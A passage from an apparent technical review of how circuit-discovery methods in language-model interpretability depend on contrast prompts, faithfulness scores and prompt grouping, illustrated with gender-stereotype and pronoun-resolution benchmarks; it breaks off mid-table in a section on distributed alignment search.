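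In the invented example, L and S both average 0 across "woman", "man", "nurse" and "mechanic". Replacing the activations on "nurse" with these averages moves the score from 2 to 0, and only the stereotype and read-out components get credit. The lexical component writes nothing on "nurse" and no longer gets credit there. On "woman", the score moves from 4 to 0, and the lexical and read-out components get the credit. But averaging is no better than a contrast prompt at dividing the read-out component into lexical and stereotypical parts.

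Averaging the contrast prompts may also give a different circuit from using them individually. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* predicts that averaging will give results similar to patching. Its gender-bias prompts contain equal numbers of female- and male-stereotyped occupations, so half of the contrast prompts use "man" and half use "woman". Averaging them would cancel their lexical genders in the example, and the score for "nurse" would fall by 2 points instead of 6.

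Haklay and colleagues separated the WinoBias sentences in which the first person is the right answer from those in which the second person is. If all 16 examples came from one of these groups, the position of the answer would be the same throughout, and a component that tracks only this position would get little credit. The purpose of the circuit is also not quite clear. Haklay and colleagues searched for the components responsible for biased predictions, using counter-stereotypical prompts with "she" that the model answered wrongly because of the stereotype. Yet they justify the average by saying that it is more likely to recover the whole coreference circuit. That circuit would include components that the model needs for resolving any pronoun, which aren't necessarily a cause of the bias.

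### How much a circuit changes with its contrast

The invented example shows that the contrast can change a circuit, but not by how much in practice. In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) measured this for two behaviours unrelated to gender stereotypes, toxic language and sycophancy (here, a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion). They built circuits from sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters.

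This method compares how often edges occur in two sets of prompts instead of using patching. Two features in neighbouring analysed layers form an edge if both are active on the same prompt and point in similar directions. The method takes each edge's frequency in the target prompts, subtracts its frequency in the contrast prompts, and keeps the 30 edges with the largest differences. As with patching, this removes anything equally common in both sets.

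Saadatinia and colleagues then kept the target prompts fixed and changed only the contrast set. They measured each new circuit's overlap with the original as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. Each circuit has 30 edges, so the overlaps correspond to the following numbers of shared edges.

| New contrast set | Toxicity: overlap | Shared edges | Sycophancy: overlap | Shared edges |
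|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sample of the same kind | 0.82 | 27 of 30 | 0.20 | 10 of 30 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.36 | 16 of 30 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| General web text | 0.07 | 4 of 30 | 0 | 0 of 30 |

Part of this instability is due to sampling. When Saadatinia and colleagues randomly redrew both the target and the contrast prompts from the same sources, the overlap was 0.43 for toxicity and 0.22 for sycophancy. The kind of contrast text clearly matters for toxicity, because a new sample of the same kind of contrast text preserved nearly all the edges, while web text preserved almost none. For sycophancy, a new sample of the same kind already replaced two thirds of the circuit, which left much less for a change of text to affect.

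The researchers also used each circuit to steer the model, by adding a vector made from the circuit's features to the residual stream at several layers. The toxicity circuit based on web text shared only four edges with the original, but it still reduced the average toxicity score by 0.118, compared with 0.167 for the original. Circuits with largely different edges can therefore have similar effects on behaviour. The sycophancy circuits based on Wikipedia and web text had no effect. Saadatinia and colleagues attribute this to the prompt format. The sycophancy prompts are multiple-choice questions and the new contrast texts are not, so the comparison can't separate sycophancy from the multiple-choice format.

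This is similar to the problem with "nurse" and "man", where the contrast also changes more than the property of interest. The experiment can't show how large the problem is for gender circuits, because it concerns other behaviours and uses a method based on features that are active together. A direct test would be to find circuits for the same occupation prompts with "man", "mechanic" and a neutral occupation as contrasts, and compare how much these circuits overlap with how much circuits from random samples of prompts overlap.

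### The output measure is also a contrast

The logit difference compares two possible answers, much as patching compares two prompts, so it doesn't change when something shifts both answers' logits equally. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this an advantage because it lets researchers leave out processes they don't want to study.

For pronouns, the process that the contrast excludes may be part of the question. Suppose a model can answer only "she", "he" or "they", and its logits after "The nurse said that" are 3, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. If a component raises the logit of "they" to 5, the probabilities become about 12%, 2% and 87%. The model now rarely assigns the nurse a gender, but the logit difference between "she" and "he" is still 2. A search based on this difference would miss the component, and a test for reduced bias based on it would show no change.

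A researcher could instead measure "they" against the average of "she" and "he", or use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next words. The divergence would register the shift to "they", but Heimersheim and Nanda note that it also tracks a lot of variation that may be irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues add that it has no direction, so it doesn't show whether an edge makes the right answer more or less likely.

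Even with a measure that includes "they", patching can detect a component only if the contrast prompt changes what that component writes. A component that supports "they" whenever a person's gender is unspecified would write the same thing after "nurse" and "mechanic", so patching it between those two prompts would not change any output measure. Changing "nurse" to "man" could reveal the component, because "man" specifies a gender.

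## Whether a faithful circuit performs the operation the task is named after

A circuit usually takes the name of the task that its prompts represent. A name like "gender agreement circuit" implies that the circuit performs a certain operation, in this case matching pronouns to people's gender. Written out, the inference has four premises:

1. The prompts are instances of an operation F.
2. The circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on these prompts.
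3. No other operation gives the same answers as F on all of them.
4. The model handles all of them in one way.

Therefore, the circuit performs F.

Faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that the circuit reproduces, supports only premise 2. If F is matching a pronoun to a person's gender, premise 1 fails for "The nurse said that" because the prompt doesn't specify the nurse's gender. Prompts that specify a gender fix this, but the other premises still need support.

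### How well faithfulness measures the match

Faithfulness is an imperfect measure even of how well a circuit reproduces the model. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally large circuits from four search methods, including EAP-IG, on four tasks. They measured each circuit's faithfulness as the closeness of its output probabilities to the full model's on 100 prompts, then counted how often it gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts from the same task. The circuit with the higher faithfulness agreed with the model less often than the other circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the search method.

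Some reversals are unsurprising, since a small change in probability can flip the answer when two candidates are close. But Geng and colleagues traced part of the problem to ablation. Replacing the signals outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit can score well just because it happens to work with the replacement signals. When Geng and colleagues restored selected original signals in 100 persistent cases, the ranking reversed in 96.

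The score is also erratic when the model's output hardly changes on the contrast prompt, because the score's denominator is then close to zero. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that this accounts for most of the extreme scores on single prompts. On one prompt, a circuit of 31 edges missed the ideal score of 1 by 0.27, but a larger circuit missed it by about 80. An occupation with a weak stereotype, such as "photographer", could cause the same problem if the contrast prompt used a neutral occupation.

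### When the stereotype gives the same answers

Even a perfect measure of faithfulness would not establish that a circuit performs the operation its task is named after. Suppose a researcher studies gender agreement with prompts such as "My sister is a nurse, isn't" and "My brother is a mechanic, isn't". The family word determines the correct pronoun. But if every female relative in the set is a nurse or secretary, and every male relative is a mechanic or pilot, the occupation also predicts the pronoun. A circuit could then get every prompt right either by matching the pronoun to the relative or by choosing the pronoun that people associate with the occupation.

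Three invented models show why faithfulness can't distinguish these operations. Let K be 1 for a female relative and −1 for a male one, and let O be 1 for an occupation stereotyped as female and −1 for one stereotyped as male. The logit of "she" minus the logit of "he" is

- 4K in the first model
- 4O in the second
- 2K + 2O in the third.

K equals O on every prompt, so all three models give 4 or −4. If the prompt about the sister who is a nurse is contrasted with the one about the brother who is a mechanic, a circuit that keeps everything its model uses has a faithfulness of (4 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 1 in all three models. In the third model, a circuit with only the family route or only the occupation route scores 0.5. A researcher who wants a score of at least 0.8 would keep both routes and could not distinguish the two by their scores.

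New prompts that follow the same pattern don't help distinguish the models. The models differ on "My brother is a nurse, isn't", where they give −4, 4 and 0. Researchers have used counter-stereotypical prompts like this to test real models. Another option is to check which words the circuit's attention heads read from, but standard edge scores don't show this because they sum over token positions.

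Calling the circuit found on "The nurse said that" a stereotype circuit doesn't fully solve the problem either. The prompts are then instances of F, but they also fit the broader operation of choosing whichever pronoun most often accompanies the noun in the training text. This operation would give "she" after "woman" as well as after "nurse", so a set that contains only occupations can't show whether the circuit is specific to stereotypes.

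The premise that no other operation fits is always false if taken literally, because a list of the right answers fits any finite set of prompts. A researcher only has to rule out other operations that the model could plausibly have learned. The GPT-2 experiments of Vig and colleagues indicate that relying on occupational stereotypes is one of these.

The problem extends beyond stereotypes, even to the circuit for indirect object identification. According to its published description, this circuit discards any name that occurs twice. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is both the repeated name and the giver, so discarding the repeated name and discarding the giver's name give the same answer. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separated the two rules by adding "Mary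 was happy" before John's gift, and in another version also "Mary sat on a bench". Both names are then repeated, so the published algorithm gives no clear answer.

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model became less certain of "Mary", but the circuit on its own hardly did. Nainani and colleagues attribute this to how researchers isolate a circuit. The heads that detect repetition normally receive input from every name. In the isolated circuit, the only name with an intact path to them is the second "John", so they always mark John for suppression. On its own, the circuit behaves as if it discarded the giver's name. The full model doesn't solve the altered prompts that way, a difference the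 original prompts couldn't have revealed.

Other researchers have also found that matching a model on some inputs is not the same as explaining it. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) trained small language models on tasks such as balancing parentheses and then simplified their internal representations. The simplified models matched the originals well on familiar kinds of input but less well on new kinds, where they sometimes failed when the originals succeeded and sometimes did better. A circuit is also a simplified version of a model, so it may also diverge from the model on new kinds of input.

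*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports a more basic problem in very small networks that compute Boolean functions, which have so few inputs that a researcher can check them all. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Even complete agreement on outputs therefore doesn't settle which steps a network takes. Language models are very different from these networks, but their size makes alternatives harder to rule out.

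*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI research should study how models develop during training, recommends testing an interpretation on inputs where the supposed mechanism still works but competing shortcuts fail. For gender agreement, these inputs would need a family word that still determines the pronoun and an occupation that no longer predicts it.

### Two mechanisms in one circuit

The argument also assumes that the model handles all the prompts in one way. Even if F were the only operation that fitted, the model might perform it in different ways for different prompts. The evidence comes from studies of tasks such as arithmetic, copying and grammar. None of these studies used stereotyped prompts, so applying their results to gender circuits is an inference.

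Rai and colleagues tested what happens when a prompt set mixes two tasks, addition and entity binding. The addition prompts were of the form "10 + 50 =". An entity-binding prompt might put a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to complete "Box D contains the". The researchers used EAP-IG to find three circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one from each task and one from an equal mix of both. Each discovery set had 600 prompts, and each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges. They then measured faithfulness on new prompts from each task separately.

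| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The single-task circuits are almost useless on each other's prompts, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. Yet the circuit found on the mixture does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit, so its scores alone give no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

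The circuit's edges support this explanation. Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28% also appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The search therefore largely combined the two mechanisms it would have found separately, rather than finding a new one common to both tasks. Llama-3.1-8B has roughly a million edges, so a 5% circuit has about 50,000, which is more than enough to include both mechanisms.

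Rai and colleagues repeated the experiment with other tasks and models. In all ten combinations that used EAP-IG, the mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks. When indirect object prompts made up only 30% of a mixture in GPT-2 small, the circuit reached 88% of the faithfulness of a dedicated circuit, and at 40% it matched the dedicated circuit. A fairly small group of occupation prompts in a larger set about gender might therefore be enough to add a separate stereotype mechanism to the circuit.

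Mixing doesn't always have this effect. When the search used EAP instead of EAP-IG, the mixture of arithmetic and entity binding produced a circuit that scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding. Rai and colleagues conclude that a search can merge mechanisms without the faithfulness score showing it, but not with every mixture.

### Variation within a single task

Researchers can easily assume that all examples of one task work alike. To test this assumption, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or vocabulary. They found a circuit for each variant and ran it on related variants. They counted a circuit as transferring if it was about as faithful on another variant as that variant's own circuit, allowing for the variation they measured by resampling the test prompts.

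Of the 136 pairs tested across three models, only 43 transferred in both directions. Another 86 transferred in one direction, and 7 in neither. One clear failure to transfer occurred in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on entity-binding prompts that list eight objects in eight boxes. On prompts asking about the last box, the circuit found on those same prompts scored 0.93, while the circuit found on prompts asking about the first box scored 0.27.

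The 86 one-way pairs are weak evidence for different mechanisms, because one circuit may contain everything in the other and more. Their median edge overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) was 0.55, about the same as the 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant had an overlap of 0.58, so most of the difference between paired circuits could come from sampling. Rai and colleagues treat only the seven pairs that failed in both directions as strong evidence, and these had a lower median overlap of 0.45.

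Three of those seven pairs make the same change, each in a different model: "Mary" and "John" become "Person X" and "Person Y" in otherwise identical sentences. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on the letter prompts, where the letter circuit scored 0.83. On the name prompts, the letter circuit scored 0.60 and the name circuit 0.73. Replacing "woman" with "nurse" also changes only the vocabulary of a fixed sentence. A model could therefore process the "woman" and "nurse" prompts differently even though the correct completion of both is a pronoun, but the experiment doesn't show that it does.

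The wording around the key words may matter too. Wu and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement, in which a model must choose a singular verb after "The book on the table" and a plural one after "The books on the table". They found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts written from several templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. They also found that circuits depended on the template in two other tasks, indirect object identification and year comparison, and in a second model of similar size.

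Models trained to have very few nonzero weights, a proposed way to get compact circuits, still used different circuits for different templates. The overlap between templates grew as the models became sparser, but so did the overlap between unrelated tasks, so the growth may only mean that the same parts were used for more tasks.

Wu and colleagues argue that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible because people can phrase the task in countless ways. This goes further than their evidence, because a model could handle countless templates with only a few circuits, and the agreement prompts fell into just two groups. But their results give a reason to check the occupation prompts of Vig and colleagues, which come from 17 templates, since a single circuit for all 17 could be an average of several.

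### Grouping the prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts before looking for circuits. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute the score of every edge for each prompt separately, instead of averaging over the prompts.
2. For each prompt, keep only the highest-scoring edges that together account for 99% of the total, ignoring whether scores are positive or negative.
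3. Use a clustering algorithm to group prompts that rely on similar edges.
4. Find a separate circuit for each group in the usual way.

The method doesn't use task labels, but when Rai and colleagues applied it to mixtures of tasks, every group in all three models contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits from indirect object groups scored near zero on almost all sequence-completion prompts, and vice versa. Random groups of the same sizes produced circuits that worked on both tasks, so dividing the prompts doesn't by itself explain the separation.

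Within a single task, the method worked less well. It separated the two variants in all seven pairs whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. For the other pairs, its circuits weren't consistently more distinct than those from random groups. Rai and colleagues also had to specify the number of variants, because the algorithm produced far too many groups without it.

A researcher could apply this method to a set that contains "The sister said that", "Mary said that" and "The nurse said that". If the model uses different edges for lexical gender, names and stereotypes, the method might group the prompts by these three types and find a circuit for each. The researcher would need to choose the contrast prompts carefully, since edge scores depend on them. If "man" were the contrast for "nurse" and "mechanic" the contrast for "sister", the groups could reflect the choice of contrast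 instead. They could also reflect the expected pronoun or the template, so the researcher would have to test each group's circuit on the other groups.

Grouping prompts by the edges they rely on can't separate two mechanisms that operate on the same prompt. In "My sister is a nurse, isn't", the family word and the occupation may both contribute to "she". If both contribute on every prompt, all the prompts rely on similar edges and don't form separate groups. The method can therefore show that a model treats some prompts differently from others, but not whether an operation or a stereotype that always agrees with it produced the answer.

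### Different edges, same mechanism

Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task. The model sees five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. It should then repeat the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training text. They found 75 circuits in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters by removing edges one at a time whenever this barely changed the output.

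In every model, the circuits for rare words differed from those for common words by more than chance would explain, but in the largest model the difference was small. Circuits for equally common words had an average overlap of only 0.39 there, compared with 0.37 for words of different frequency. Edges that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range also helped on the others. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added these edges to the ones common to all ranges, accuracy on other ranges rose 81% to 97% as much as on the range the edges came from. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model.

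The likely explanation is redundancy. A model may have several routes that do the same job, and small differences between prompts determine which ones the search keeps. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect real differences by training small models to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Ablation confirmed that the models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference.

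These results weaken Wu and colleagues' conclusion from templates, because low overlap doesn't show that two circuits work differently. Rai and colleagues' seven pairs are better evidence, since each circuit did worse on the other's prompts. On the other hand, word frequency doesn't change what the model has to do. "Sister" and "nurse" carry different kinds of gender information, so there is more reason to expect a model to process them differently than to expect it to process common and rare words differently.

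Nainani and colleagues provide further evidence that models reuse circuits. When they searched for new circuits on the prompts with a repeated "Mary", they recovered every attention head of the original indirect object circuit. The edges overlapped by 92% when "Mary" occurred twice and by 85% when it occurred three times, and the differences were additional edges from the extra words. The model seems to handle these prompts with much the same components as the original ones, although the original circuit alone doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour on them.

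Not all circuits for the same task are interchangeable. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small under thousands of combinations of published settings, such as the type of ablation and the measure of faithfulness. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges, and their behaviour agreed barely more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). Of the two most common results, one placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and the other mainly in late layers. Much of this variation came from differences in circuit size, but the location still differed in 27% of pairs among circuits of equal size.

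*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, gives another example from the same task and model. One search method produced a circuit that scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two tests of faithfulness, but its fifteen highest-ranked components included none of the attention heads in the published circuit. The fifteen did include all twelve of GPT-2 small's MLP layers.

### Components that serve many tasks

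A circuit made largely of MLP layers may be faithful because the model needs those layers for almost everything. Li and Subramani tested how specific circuits are to their tasks, using five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification and school science questions. For each task, they compared how much accuracy fell when they disabled its own circuit with the average fall when they disabled the circuits of the other five tasks. If circuits were specific, disabling a task's own circuit should reduce accuracy much more.

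They did this for circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers, and again for circuits made of single MLP neurons. They also measured how much of the circuit for a single prompt consisted of parts that recurred in at least half of the task's prompts. With EAP-IG, they found the following:

| | Heads and MLP layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Extra accuracy lost when disabling the task's own circuit | 0.7 percentage points | 29.4 percentage points |
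| Median share of a prompt's circuit that recurs across the task | 88.6% | 3.9% |

For circuits made of heads and MLP layers, disabling an unrelated task's circuit therefore did almost as much damage as disabling the task's own. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Circuits made of neurons were far more specific, but they varied so much from prompt to prompt that they hardly described the task as a whole. A second search method gave gaps of 5.4 and 26.8 points. Features from sparse autoencoders, which should be easier to interpret than neurons, were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent in the one model where Li and Subramani tried them.

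This is compatible with the finding that circuits for arithmetic and entity binding fail on each other's prompts. Rai and colleagues kept a set of edges and ablated everything else, whereas Li and Subramani disabled whole components. Two tasks can depend on the same MLP layer but use different connections into and out of it. Disabling the layer then harms both tasks, but keeping only one task's connections doesn't support the other.

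The overlap between two gender circuits should be compared with the overlap between circuits for different tasks. Li and Subramani found that the component-level circuits EAP-IG produced for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. If the circuits for "The woman said that" and "The nurse said that" shared the same proportion of their heads and MLP layers, this wouldn't be evidence of a common gender mechanism, because circuits for addition and science questions might overlap just as much.

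## Tests that set the stereotype against the context

A prompt such as "My brother is a nurse, isn't" is a counter-stereotypical item because its correct answer, "he", goes against the stereotype. In a pro-stereotypical item, the correct answer agrees with the stereotype.

A test needs both pro-stereotypical and counter-stereotypical items, because a low score on counter-stereotypical items alone could mean either that the model follows the stereotype or that it can't do the task. A model that used only the context would do equally well on both kinds, while one that used only the stereotype would get every pro-stereotypical item right and every counter-stereotypical item wrong. The gap between the two scores measures the influence of the stereotype. If the stereotype helps on pro-stereotypical items as much as it hurts on counter-stereotypical ones, the average of the two scores shows how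 much the model gets from the context.

### The WinoBias sentences

Haklay and colleagues built their version of WinoBias from 33 pairs of sentence templates and 32 occupations, choosing templates in which the occupations don't affect the right answer. Each pair of templates gives eight conditions. "Female" and "Male" refer to the pronoun, "Pro" and "Anti" to whether the right answer fits the stereotype, and "I" and "II" to whether the right answer is the person named first or second. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B chose each occupation. In a small share of cases it chose neither.

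| Condition | Who offers apples to whom | Reason | Right answer | Model chose right answer | Model chose other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Female-I | nurse to doctor | she had too many | nurse | 81.6% | 17.0% |
| Anti-Female-I | doctor to nurse | she had too many | doctor | 34.5% | 64.8% |
| Pro-Female-II | doctor to nurse | she might like them | nurse | 75.9% | 23.2% |
| Anti-Female-II | nurse to doctor | she might like them | doctor | 29.2% | 69.5% |
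| Pro-Male-I | doctor to nurse | he had too many | doctor | 79.2% | 19.3% |
| Anti-Male-I | nurse to doctor | he had too many | nurse | 51.9% | 47.4% |
| Pro-Male-II | nurse to doctor | he might like them | doctor | 61.7% | 37.8% |
| Anti-Male-II | doctor to nurse | he might like them | nurse | 35.8% | 63.0% |

The clearest comparison is between Pro-Male-I and Anti-Female-I, which differ only in the pronoun. The doctor has too many apples in both, and changing "he" to "she" lowers the share of right answers from 79.2% to 34.5%.

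On average, Llama-3-8B was right on 74.6% of the pro-stereotypical items and 37.9% of the counter-stereotypical ones, a gap of about 37 percentage points. The two scores average 56%, and a model that ignored the context would average about 50%. Llama-3-8B therefore made little use of context such as who had too many apples or who might like them. Someone who saw only the pro-stereotypical items would have concluded that it could usually work out whom a pronoun refers to.

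### Which answers the circuit explains

For their main WinoBias circuit, Haklay and colleagues used only Anti-Female-I items that the model got wrong. They measured the circuit's faithfulness by how often its most likely next word matched the full model's. The circuit counts as faithful on "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them" only if it predicts "nurse", which is the wrong answer.

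The search for the circuit left out the 34.5% of items that the model got right. That is a reasonable way to study a bias, and the circuit may show how the model arrives at the stereotyped answer. But it can't show what lets the model follow the context instead in the items that were left out.

Some of the selected errors may have causes other than the stereotype. On Pro-Female-I items, where the stereotype supports the right answer, the model chose the wrong person 17% of the time. If such errors were equally common on Anti-Female-I items, they would make up about a quarter of the wrong answers there.

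The selected items also fit a rule unrelated to gender. In Anti-Female-I sentences, the wrong answer is always the person named second, so a circuit that chose the occupation closest to the pronoun would match the model every time. This explanation is unlikely, because across all eight conditions the model chose the person named first slightly more often (55%). Running the circuit on Anti-Female-II items, where the stereotyped answer is the person named first, would test it directly. Haklay and colleagues analyse those items separately.

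### What makes a fair control

A counter-stereotypical item is useful only if it differs from its pro-stereotypical partner in the right way. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) looked for flaws in four widely used stereotype tests: StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and Winogender. The last two are about occupations and pronouns. They inspected all 120 Winogender templates and 100 items from each part of the other tests. They found no flaws in 58% of the Winogender templates. Some WinoBias sentences require knowledge of the world, like the one about apples, while a reader can resolve others from grammar alone. Only 22% of the first kind and 38% of the second were free of flaws. For StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, the figures were between 0% and 6%.

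One common flaw is that the two sentences of a pair differ in more than one way. A CrowS-Pairs item compares "He is Asian and nerdy" with "She is white and outgoing", which changes gender, race and personality together. Changing only the pronoun doesn't prevent all such problems. In a WinoBias sentence, a labourer persuades a clerk to give up because "he" or "she" was stronger, and the word "stronger" brings in a second stereotype.

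Other items lack a clear correct answer. In one WinoBias sentence, a supervisor berates an accountant "for his poor behavior", and the answer key lists the supervisor as the referent of "his". Most readers would probably choose the accountant, and a model that did the same would be marked wrong despite understanding the sentence.

The option meant to contradict a stereotype may also fail to do so. One StereoSet item offers "bureaucrat" and "bee keeper" as descriptions of a civil servant, but being a beekeeper doesn't contradict any stereotype about civil servants. Another item describes a mother as either "caring" or "mean". Blodgett and colleagues point out that the harmful belief is that mothers are more caring than fathers, which this pair can't test because it never mentions a father.

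Whether an item is counter-stereotypical can depend on the model. WinoBias classifies accountants, auditors and bakers as stereotypically female. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) recorded which pronoun ten models favoured for various occupations when the text gave no clue. Eight of the ten favoured "he" for all three. For those eight, a sentence about an accountant and a mechanic contains two occupations associated with men, so it does not set one stereotype against another.

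A flawed control can also lead researchers to misread a model's components. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly attention heads in three Qwen models attended to the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical words in StereoSet's gender items. Certain clusters of heads attended more to the stereotypical word when the model chose the stereotypical answer, and more to the anti-stereotypical word when it chose the anti-stereotypical answer. These heads may simply attend to whichever answer the model is about to give, so calling them stereotype heads would go beyond the evidence.

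### Three rules and three pronouns

*Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) introduces RUFF, a dataset that avoids several of these problems. Each item first refers to a person with a pronoun, as in "The accountant had just eaten a big meal so her stomach was full". The last sentence leaves a gap for that person's pronoun, as in "The accountant was asked about ___ charges for preparing tax returns". Up to five distractor sentences between these two refer to someone else with a different pronoun. The templates cover 60 occupations and yield more than five million items.

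The right answer is clear to people. One of the researchers and an annotator each filled the gaps in 600 items, and both were right 99.8% of the time. The models tested did much worse, and a single distractor sentence lowered their accuracy by 34 percentage points on average.

Gautam and colleagues divided the wrong answers into distraction errors, which repeat the distractor's pronoun, and bias errors, which give the pronoun the model prefers for the occupation without any context. They set aside cases where the two pronouns were the same. Between 74% and 93% of the remaining errors were one of these two types. In decoder-only models, which predict text from left to right, distraction errors were the main type and became more common as the researchers added distractors. All the models in the circuit studies described so far are decoder-only.

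Trinley and colleagues used RUFF to look for the causes of these answers inside ten decoder-only models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions. They considered only "he", "she" and "they", and at most one distractor. One of their prompts begins "The technician thought that they had been having a bad day". The next sentence is "The customer felt energetic; she had slept deeply", and the model then has to fill the gap in "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair". Three rules give three different answers:

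- Context: use the pronoun that the text gave the technician ("they"). Trinley and colleagues call this group binding.
- Recency: repeat the latest pronoun ("she").
- Stereotype: use the pronoun that the model prefers for technicians without context ("he").

Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that the right answer in RUFF is always the first pronoun in the text. The design therefore can't distinguish a model that links "they" to the technician from one that repeats the first pronoun. Putting the customer's sentence first would separate these two rules, but Trinley and colleagues use that order only in their search for attention heads.

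### How distributed alignment search works

To find out whether a model uses a rule, Trinley and colleagues needed to change one piece of information, such as the technician's pronoun, without changing the rest. Ordinary patching may be too coarse, because one vector can hold several pieces of information spread over the same numbers. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) proposed distributed alignment search as a solution in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*.

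They illustrate the problem with a small network that answers yes only if both of its inputs, a and b, are 1. It computes two numbers:

h₁ = 0.94a − 0.34b

h₂ = 0.34a + 0.94b

and answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. When a is 0 and b is 1, the two numbers are −0.34 and 0.94, and the answer is no. When both inputs are 1, they are 0.60 and 1.28, and the answer is yes.

Suppose a researcher thinks that h₁ stores a. Replacing −0.34 with 0.60 should have the same effect as changing a to 1, and the answer should become yes. But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is still no. The network does store a, but spreads it over both numbers. If the researcher first rotates the pair of numbers by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are a and b. Replacing the first coordinate with 1 and rotating back gives 0.60 and 1.28, and the network answers yes.

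In a language model, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so the method learns it:

1. Run the model on a source prompt and store the residual stream at one layer.
2. Run it on a base prompt up to the same layer.
3. Rotate both vectors, replace some of the base's coordinates with the source's, and rotate back.
4. Let the model finish, and adjust the rotation so that the answer comes closer to what the rule predicts.

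The method replaces coordinates along a set of directions in the residual stream, called a subspace. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis. Trinley and colleagues used the version from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which also learns how many coordinates to replace.

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of replacements after which the model gives the answer the rule predicts. A score of 1 means the prediction is always right. With three pronouns, random answers would score about a third.

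A high score doesn't prove that the model normally uses the subspace. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that a replacement can have the desired effect through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary text. Suppose the value along one direction in the stream is 1 for "she" and −1 for "he", but no later component reads it. The value along another direction strongly affects the answer but is always 0 on ordinary text. The base prompt has the values (−1, 0) and the source has (1, 0). Patching along the diagonal between the two directions changes the base to (0, 1). The second value is no longer 0, so the answer changes. Because distributed alignment search adjusts the rotation until the answers change, it can find such a diagonal.

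Geiger and colleagues studied a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. They found separate representations of two words, such as "dog" and "mammal", in a subspace that had seemed to represent the relation between them. Similarly, a subspace that changes the technician's pronoun might hold only a pronoun and an occupation, without a link between them.

### What the search found

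Trinley and colleagues built three diagnostic sets of 14,400 items each. In each set, two rules predict the same pronoun after the replacement and the third predicts a different one. The table gives the paper's example for each set. In all three examples, the stereotypical pronoun for the technician is "he".

| Rule that the set isolates | Technician's pronoun in base and source | Customer's pronoun in base | Context predicts | Recency predicts | Stereotype predicts |
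|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | they, she | she | she | she | he |
| Recency | they, he | she | he | she | he |
| Context | they, she | he | she | he | he |

The source prompts don't mention a customer. The predictions combine the technician's pronoun from the source with the customer's from the base.

In these examples, the base and the source name the same occupation, so the replacement can't bring in a different stereotype. If the model then answers "he" in the first set, the new coordinates may carry the stereotype, or they may just disrupt the pronouns in the text, so that the model falls back on its usual choice. A source about a nurse would help distinguish these two explanations.

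The researchers trained rotations for the six models with up to 13 billion parameters. The next table shows the interchange intervention accuracy of each rule on the set designed to isolate it.

| Model | Context | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
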